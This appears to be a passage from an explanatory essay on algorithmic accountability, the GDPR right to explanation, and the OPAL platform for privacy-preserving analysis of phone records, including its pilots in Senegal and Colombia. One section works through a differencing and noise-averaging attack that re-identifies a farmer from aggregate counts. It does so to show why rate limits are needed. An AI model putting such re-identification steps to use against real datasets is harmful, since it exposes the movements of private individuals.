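The applicant now knows that no employee changed the rule to exclude her. If the bank also gives her the key to B, she can check that it used the right figures. The bank publishes a new commitment whenever it updates its model, which leaves a dated record of each version. For decisions that involve chance, such as a visa lottery, the scheme generates all the random choices from one recorded starting number, so a court can replay the draw. The official must not be able to control that number.

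The scheme does not make the rule fair. If the sealed rule refuses everyone from a poor district, the bank can apply it to every applicant and produce a valid proof each time. Kroll and colleagues say that consistent procedure does not guarantee good policy. The bank could also prove particular properties of the rule, such as that an applicant's score would be the same if her recorded gender were reversed. But a rule can pass that test and still discriminate through a proxy for gender. Somebody still has to examine the rule, and the scheme guarantees that the rule a court examines is the one the bank used.

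Computing overhead is a further limit. A research summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a system that produces zero-knowledge proofs about the training of logistic regression, a standard and fairly simple statistical model that a bank could often explain directly. Its developers say they still need to reduce the overhead and extend the method to larger models.

### Does EU law give a right to an explanation?

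In 2018 Lepri and colleagues cited the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), with its "right to an explanation", as an example of legislation against intentional opacity. At the time, scholars disagreed about whether the right existed. The phrase about obtaining an explanation of a decision appears only in a recital in the regulation's non-binding preamble. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in 2017 that the binding text gave people only a limited right to information about how a system works in general. Selbst and Powles replied the same year that the regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, and that information is meaningful only if it helps a person understand and contest the decision.

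The EU Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation, and Lepri and colleagues include it in their 2021 survey of techniques. In the loan example above, the applicant would be told that without the missed payment she would have scored 60% and got the loan.

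The ruling supports the authors' claim that the right exists, but it makes that right a poor example of a law that promotes open-source systems. A company that claims trade secrets must show the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests involved and decides how much the person may see. Member states may not make trade secrets an automatic reason to refuse every request. The applicant gets an account of her case that she can understand, and the code can stay private. In Burrell's terms, the ruling addresses illiterate opacity at least as much as intentional opacity.

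The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, though the court ruled in 2023 that a credit agency's score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers significant decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those for credit scoring, even when an employee makes the final choice. The person affected can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed the duties for these high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. Since the right depends on a system's high-risk status, applicants can probably rely on it only from then.

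### From explanation to accountability

An explanation is of little use if nobody has to act on it. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) considers the party responsible for a system accountable only if other people can demand information from it, discuss that information and impose a sanction. This is stricter than the definition in the 2018 article, where a party is accountable if it accepts responsibility. By Kun's standard, too much of today's AI is unaccountable, because neither market pressure nor the law reliably forces companies to answer for their systems.

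Kun contrasts two cases. The hiring company pymetrics gave outside auditors access to its code and staff, and they confirmed that it kept its promise to test every model for large gaps in selection rates between groups. The auditors had agreed to give the company 30 days to fix any faults before they published, and publication was the only sanction. They also tested it against a standard it had chosen itself, so even a good audit can leave the most contested question, which standard to use, unexamined. In Houston, the school district used a secret commercial algorithm to rate teachers, and the ratings influenced dismissals and pay. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software produced the ratings. The teachers won in court, but only about a decade after the district introduced the algorithm.

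Most challenges to a decision will end up with a human reviewer, who may be a weak safeguard. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, cite several studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept a model's advice whether or not it was right. They also compare, under British law, two ways of alerting a loan officer to an uncertain prediction. The system can withhold the prediction, so that the officer decides alone, or show it with a warning. Predictions are likely to be uncertain more often for applicants from groups with thin or patchy credit records, so withholding uncertain predictions would send more of these applicants to manual review, which is slower and less consistent. Sargeant and colleagues think the warning is legally safer, but say it is unclear whether it leads to better decisions.

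They also point out that a loan officer can't predict any better than the model whether an applicant will repay. A reviewer can help more by checking the facts of the case, such as whether a debt belongs to somebody else or an illness explains a missed payment. The applicant can raise these points only if she knows that the debt or the missed payment counted against her.

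## Giving the people concerned a say in how data are used

By the time an applicant challenges a refused loan, somebody has already collected the data, decided what to predict and deployed the model. Lepri, Pentland and their co-authors want the people concerned to have a say at these earlier stages too, especially when phone or bank records guide decisions about public goods. They also want the raw records to stay where they are, because released copies are hard to control.

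### Why removing names is not enough

The traditional way to share personal data is to delete the names and blur some of the details first. This works badly for location data, because a person's movements can identify them almost as well as a name. In 2013 a team including Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye, a privacy researcher now at Imperial College London, studied this in the records of 1.5 million people. In an interview with Vallet (2019), *Moving beyond de-identification will allow us to find a balance*, de Montjoye explained that four random points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out a person 95% of the time.

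A snooper must first know the four points, but a colleague or neighbour may already know them, such as the office on Monday morning, a clinic on Tuesday, a school gate and a restaurant. Once the snooper finds the matching record, the rest of it shows where else that person went. In *OPAL*, a 2017 note for the phone company Orange, de Cordes, de Montjoye and Smoreda list supposedly anonymous databases in which researchers or journalists had re-identified people, including German browsing histories and Australian medical data.

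Heavier blurring protects people better but makes the data less useful. De Montjoye and his co-authors add that whoever publishes the file must guess every future use. Someone planning a bridge needs data on rush-hour journeys within a city, while someone studying malaria needs data on journeys between the regions where it is common. A single blurred file may not suit either.

### Data stores, living labs and cooperatives

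One alternative is to let each person keep their own data in a personal data store. Pentland helped design one, which de Montjoye, Shmueli and colleagues describe in *openPDS*. An app sends a question to the store and receives only the answer. A music app, for example, could receive confirmation that its user is out running, but not the route.

A second approach is the living lab. The 2017 chapter describes one in Trento with more than 100 volunteer families. A living lab can show whether people understand the controls they are given and bother to use them, which is hard to learn from a survey. But people who volunteer to share their data may be more relaxed about it than their neighbours, so the lab is a poor guide to what everyone else would accept.

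The 2021 article adds data cooperatives, whose members pool their data and decide together how others may use the data. A cooperative could bargain with a phone company, which a single customer can hardly do. It could also spare its members the work of judging every request themselves, which users of personal data stores have to do.

The Open Algorithms project (OPAL) is the mechanism the authors took furthest in practice, and it gives individuals less control than a data store or a cooperative would. The phone company keeps the data, and a committee considers requests to use them. Letouzé directed the project and Pentland sat on its executive committee, so their papers describe a project they helped build.

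### How OPAL answers a question

Suppose a health ministry wants to know how people travel between regions with malaria. It asks the phone company to run an algorithm on its call detail records rather than hand them over. De Cordes and colleagues explain how the ministry would get that algorithm approved. It first looks in a library of existing algorithms. If none fits, a developer writes a new one and publishes it for other scientists to review. Technicians then test the code and check that it meets the privacy requirements. Finally, a local body that includes lawyers, members of civil society and a representative of the phone company considers whether the intended use is ethical.

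In the 2018 article, Lepri and colleagues add that experts, public institutions or representatives of the affected communities digitally sign the approved algorithm. The signature lets anyone detect later changes to the code, and other organisations can reuse the signed version as a template.

The company may still refuse to run the algorithm. If it agrees, the algorithm runs on the company's servers, behind its firewall. It processes each customer's records separately, under a pseudonym that changes with every run, so nobody can use the pseudonyms to link results across runs. The platform then combines the individual results and checks that the total does not expose anyone. The company can filter the answer further before the ministry sees it.

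As a last step, Lepri and colleagues suggest logging a cryptographic hash of each query and each answer. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. An auditor who later receives a copy of the query can compute its hash and compare it with the log. Like the cryptographic proofs for loan decisions, a match shows that nobody has tampered with the record, but not that the query was a good idea.

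### How a count can expose a person

In *OPAL*, Oehmichen, Jain and colleagues (2019) present the finished platform and discuss an algorithm for population density as an example. In outline, such an algorithm assigns each customer to a place, and the platform counts the customers in each area. Two such counts together can reveal a lot about a person, even though a single count reveals little.

In an invented case, a farmer is the only customer who lives within reach of mast C. An analyst asks how many customers spent Tuesday night near masts A, B or C and gets 640. She then asks about A and B alone and gets 639. If she knows that nobody else goes near C at night, she has learned that the farmer was at home. On Wednesday both answers are 652, so he was away, or at least did not use his phone. A rule that suppresses every count below 20 would not protect him, because all four counts are above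 20.

If the platform adds random noise by raising or lowering each count by a few customers, the analyst can learn little from a difference of one. But if the noise is fresh for every answer, the analyst can ask each question 400 times and take the average. This reduces a standard deviation of 3 to 0.15, so the analyst can single out the farmer again. The platform therefore also has to limit repeated questions.

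De Montjoye and his colleague Andrea Gadotti told Vallet that OPAL combines several such layers. It adds noise, suppresses some queries, limits their rate and keeps a full log, while an ethics board vets the algorithms and the organisations that use them. Restricting analysts to approved algorithms rules out many attacks, but not the one on the farmer if the algorithm lets analysts choose the area freely. The two researchers said that how to build a useful system that withstands every attack is an open research question.

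Gadotti had good reason to be cautious, because in his doctoral thesis, *Beyond de-identification* (2022), he attacked Diffix, a commercial system that, like OPAL, answers queries without releasing the data. He exploited the noise Diffix adds and needed very few queries to infer a sensitive fact about a person with high accuracy. He presents OPAL as a layered defence, in which an attacker who gets past one barrier meets another. This lowers the risk in practice but gives no mathematical guarantee, and some of the barriers work only if somebody reads the logs and rejects bad requests.

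### The pilots in Senegal and Colombia

OPAL's builders wanted to do more than protect privacy. *OPAL’s vision to leverage data for societal development* (Pentland and Letouzé, 2017) describes first sending the algorithms to the data, then designing their use with local people "instead of imposing external perspectives and expertise". The second step is meant to counter the top-down planning that the 2017 chapter calls the "tyranny of data".

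The project's first substantial funding was a $250,000 grant from the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data and a World Bank trust fund. France's development agency, the AFD, followed with €1.5 million. The project worked with the national statistical offices of Senegal and Colombia and with the phone companies Sonatel and Telefónica.

The team held interviews and two workshops in 2017 to find out what people wanted from the data. According to Julie Ricard of the Data-Pop Alliance, in *Open Algorithms*, 48 people from 24 organisations attended the workshop in Dakar, and 35 professionals attended the one in Bogotá. The team collected 46 proposed uses for Senegal and 40 for Colombia. The Senegalese proposals were mainly about health, jobs, education and farming, while the Colombian ones tended to be about transport, demographics, farming and the aftermath of the civil conflict.

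Eleven of Senegal's 46 ideas came from the Dakar workshop, but the Bogotá workshop produced no new ones. Its participants discussed four uses that the team had already collected. Ricard also reports that the project lacked the staff to keep up momentum in Colombia afterwards.

Each country was to have an ethics council, called CODE after its French and Spanish acronym. Under plans from May 2018, each council would have 10 to 12 member organisations, each with one unpaid representative (OPAL, 2018). Terms would last one year, and the councils would meet quarterly. They would advise on privacy, bias and sensitive uses, and hear complaints from communities.

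The first version of the technology in Senegal displayed only ready-made figures on population density, call volume and migration, calculated from 2013 records. Six organisations in Senegal and five in Colombia signed up as testers. By the time of GPSDD's *OPAL Case Study*, which covers progress in 2018, a fuller platform was running end to end on real Senegalese data and undergoing security tests. One tester, the Senegalese research organisation IPAR, planned to map weekly markets and learn how people travelled to them.

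This was a technical achievement, but its effects are unclear. GPSDD placed the project at the second of three stages, before any effect on decisions, and hoped to document such effects in a later study. No independent evaluation in English seems to have followed, and there is no well-documented case of the pilots changing a government's decision.

### Who had a say?

The pilots only partly met Pentland and Letouzé's own aim. Most of the people consulted represented institutions. The interview list for Senegal includes the statistics agency, the prime minister's office, Orange-Sonatel, Deloitte and the UN's population fund. Colombia's includes government departments, a university and several research groups. These are sensible people to ask about gaps in official statistics, but they are mostly future users of the data. The people whose calls make up the data had little direct part.

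Critics of such exercises usually say that consultation can give a project legitimacy while leaving the important decisions with the people who already made them. OPAL is open to this criticism because its councils mainly give advice, and the phone company can reject an algorithm that everyone else has approved. De Cordes and colleagues present this control as a benefit for the company, which could use it to cut off access during an armed conflict, for example. That might protect customers from a dangerous government, but the same power would let the company block a study that embarrassed it.

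In the council's defence, millions of customers cannot review code, so somebody has to represent them, and a council with civil-society members is better than a private contract between a company and a ministry. Participants in the workshops also made substantive contributions. They raised privacy and the risk of political capture, and they suggested a separate body to decide who should sit on the council. This suggestion addresses the central problem, since a council's independence depends largely on who appoints it.

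The Colombian case shows why membership of the council matters. Fundación Ideas para la Paz, a research group that works on the country's conflict, tested the platform and also sat on the council as a civil-society member. It proposed three uses of the phone records. The first was to estimate how many people the conflict had displaced, on which official data were poor. The second was to find out where small-scale drug dealing had moved after the authorities intervened in the Bronx, a district of Bogotá, and which areas were likely to become distribution centres. The third was to trace which prisons had links to people running extortion schemes by phone.

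GPSDD describes these ideas as ways to fill a serious gap in knowledge, and the foundation had a reasonable argument for them, because the army and police had shared no figures after 2015. But the foundation proposed the most sensitive uses and also sat on the council meant to advise on such uses. The case study does not report how the council handled this overlap.

OPAL's privacy layers would do little about the main danger in the drug-dealing proposal, which is that a map of likely distribution centres could bring more police to a neighbourhood without identifying anyone. As with the London crime study, labelling an area would affect its residents even if they had done nothing wrong or didn't own a phone. De Cordes and colleagues call this problem "group privacy", and it is one of their reasons for adding an ethics review to the technical checks.

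### What OPAL leaves out

In the 2018 article, Lepri and colleagues acknowledge other limits. OPAL does not govern what a company does with its own data. A ministry needs three approvals to count journeys, but the phone company could use the same records to score its customers for loans without any council seeing the algorithm. OPAL also does not make the data themselves open, which the authors consider unrealistic for records that are commercially valuable and highly private.

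OPAL does not correct biased data either. Suppose two districts have 1,000 inhabitants each, but 800 people have a phone in the first and only 500 in the second. Even a flawless, approved algorithm will count 800 and 500 people. If a ministry distributes 1,300 mosquito nets in proportion to these counts, the second district will get 300 fewer nets than the first, although its population is the same. *From pilots to policy*, a World Bank blog post on phone data in West Africa, warns that such data under-represent women, the elderly and the poor.

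Another objection concerns the business model, under which the builders planned to offer basic figures free and charge for more detailed ones. In *Official statistics and big data in Latin America*, Arruda D'alva and Paraná (2024) studied three cases in which statistical offices turned to privately held data. They conclude that companies' control of the data has kept states from using them for official statistics, and that partnerships backed by international organisations have served to test markets for data. On this view, a statistical office that pays for figures may come to depend on a company for facts about its country's population.

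The Data-Pop Alliance lists this article among OPAL's resources as support for the project's values. But OPAL is itself a partnership between companies and states, with international backing, so the criticism applies to it as well. The best defence is that donors' money runs out, and without some income a platform may disappear just as a ministry has learned to rely on it.

### From phone records to floods

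OPAL expanded more slowly than planned. In the 2018 article, Lepri and colleagues expected it to reach two more countries by the end of that year. In May 2018, OPAL planned to reach at least ten emerging economies and two industries by 2025. But in 2022, Gadotti named only Senegal and Colombia as places where the system had been deployed.

In early 2020 the founders asked Flowminder, a foundation with long experience of phone data, to take over the work with phone companies. Flowminder adopted the idea but used its own software, FlowKit, which also runs behind the phone company's firewall and releases only aggregate figures. The founders moved to an advisory board, and Flowminder kept the final say.

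Its first project under the new arrangement was in Haiti, with the phone company Digicel. Flowminder reported that FlowKit was already in use there and in Ghana, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Namibia and Mozambique. So the practice of sending code to the data had spread beyond the two pilots, though not through OPAL's own platform. Flowminder planned national committees with civil-society members, much like the CODE. It also planned to adjust its estimates for bias, but only in the paid part of the service. The free part would offer three months of older data from the Covid-19 pandemic.

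Data-Pop Alliance now uses the OPAL name for a different kind of product. In 2023 the UN's World Food Programme gave $130,000 to a Data-Pop Alliance project on climate migration and flooding in Senegal. Data-Pop Alliance planned to combine Sonatel's phone records with satellite images, surveys and official statistics, and to launch by the end of 2024. Its current description, *OPAL for Public Data and Good*, presents a flood-response platform being piloted in Senegal. The description lists satellite images, sensors and input from communities as sources. It doesn't name phone records, though the "different datasets" it also mentions could include them.

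The same page cites a project in Morocco as proof that OPAL's technology works. That project used Google Trends, satellite observations and an online survey on Facebook, so it provides little evidence of whether outsiders can safely query a phone company's private records.

The flood platform is also more ambitious than the original OPAL, which supplied statistics about areas and left officials to draw their own conclusions. The new platform uses machine learning to predict where a flood will hit and whom it will affect, and recommends where to place pumps and how to allocate cash transfers. If officials follow these recommendations, the platform will influence who gets help. Residents would then need a way to dispute its predictions as well as a chance to contribute data.

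Elsewhere in West Africa, The Gambia's statistical office obtains phone data through a less novel arrangement. World Bank economists report that it worked with the telecoms regulator to become the first statistical office in the region with formal, lasting access. The office has used the data for migration statistics that would otherwise have needed a far more expensive survey. The economists stress that such an agreement must settle who hosts the data, who decides how they are used and who checks that privacy rules are followed. OPAL's builders had asked the same questions, but in The Gambia the regulator, which has legal power over the phone companies, helped to answer them.
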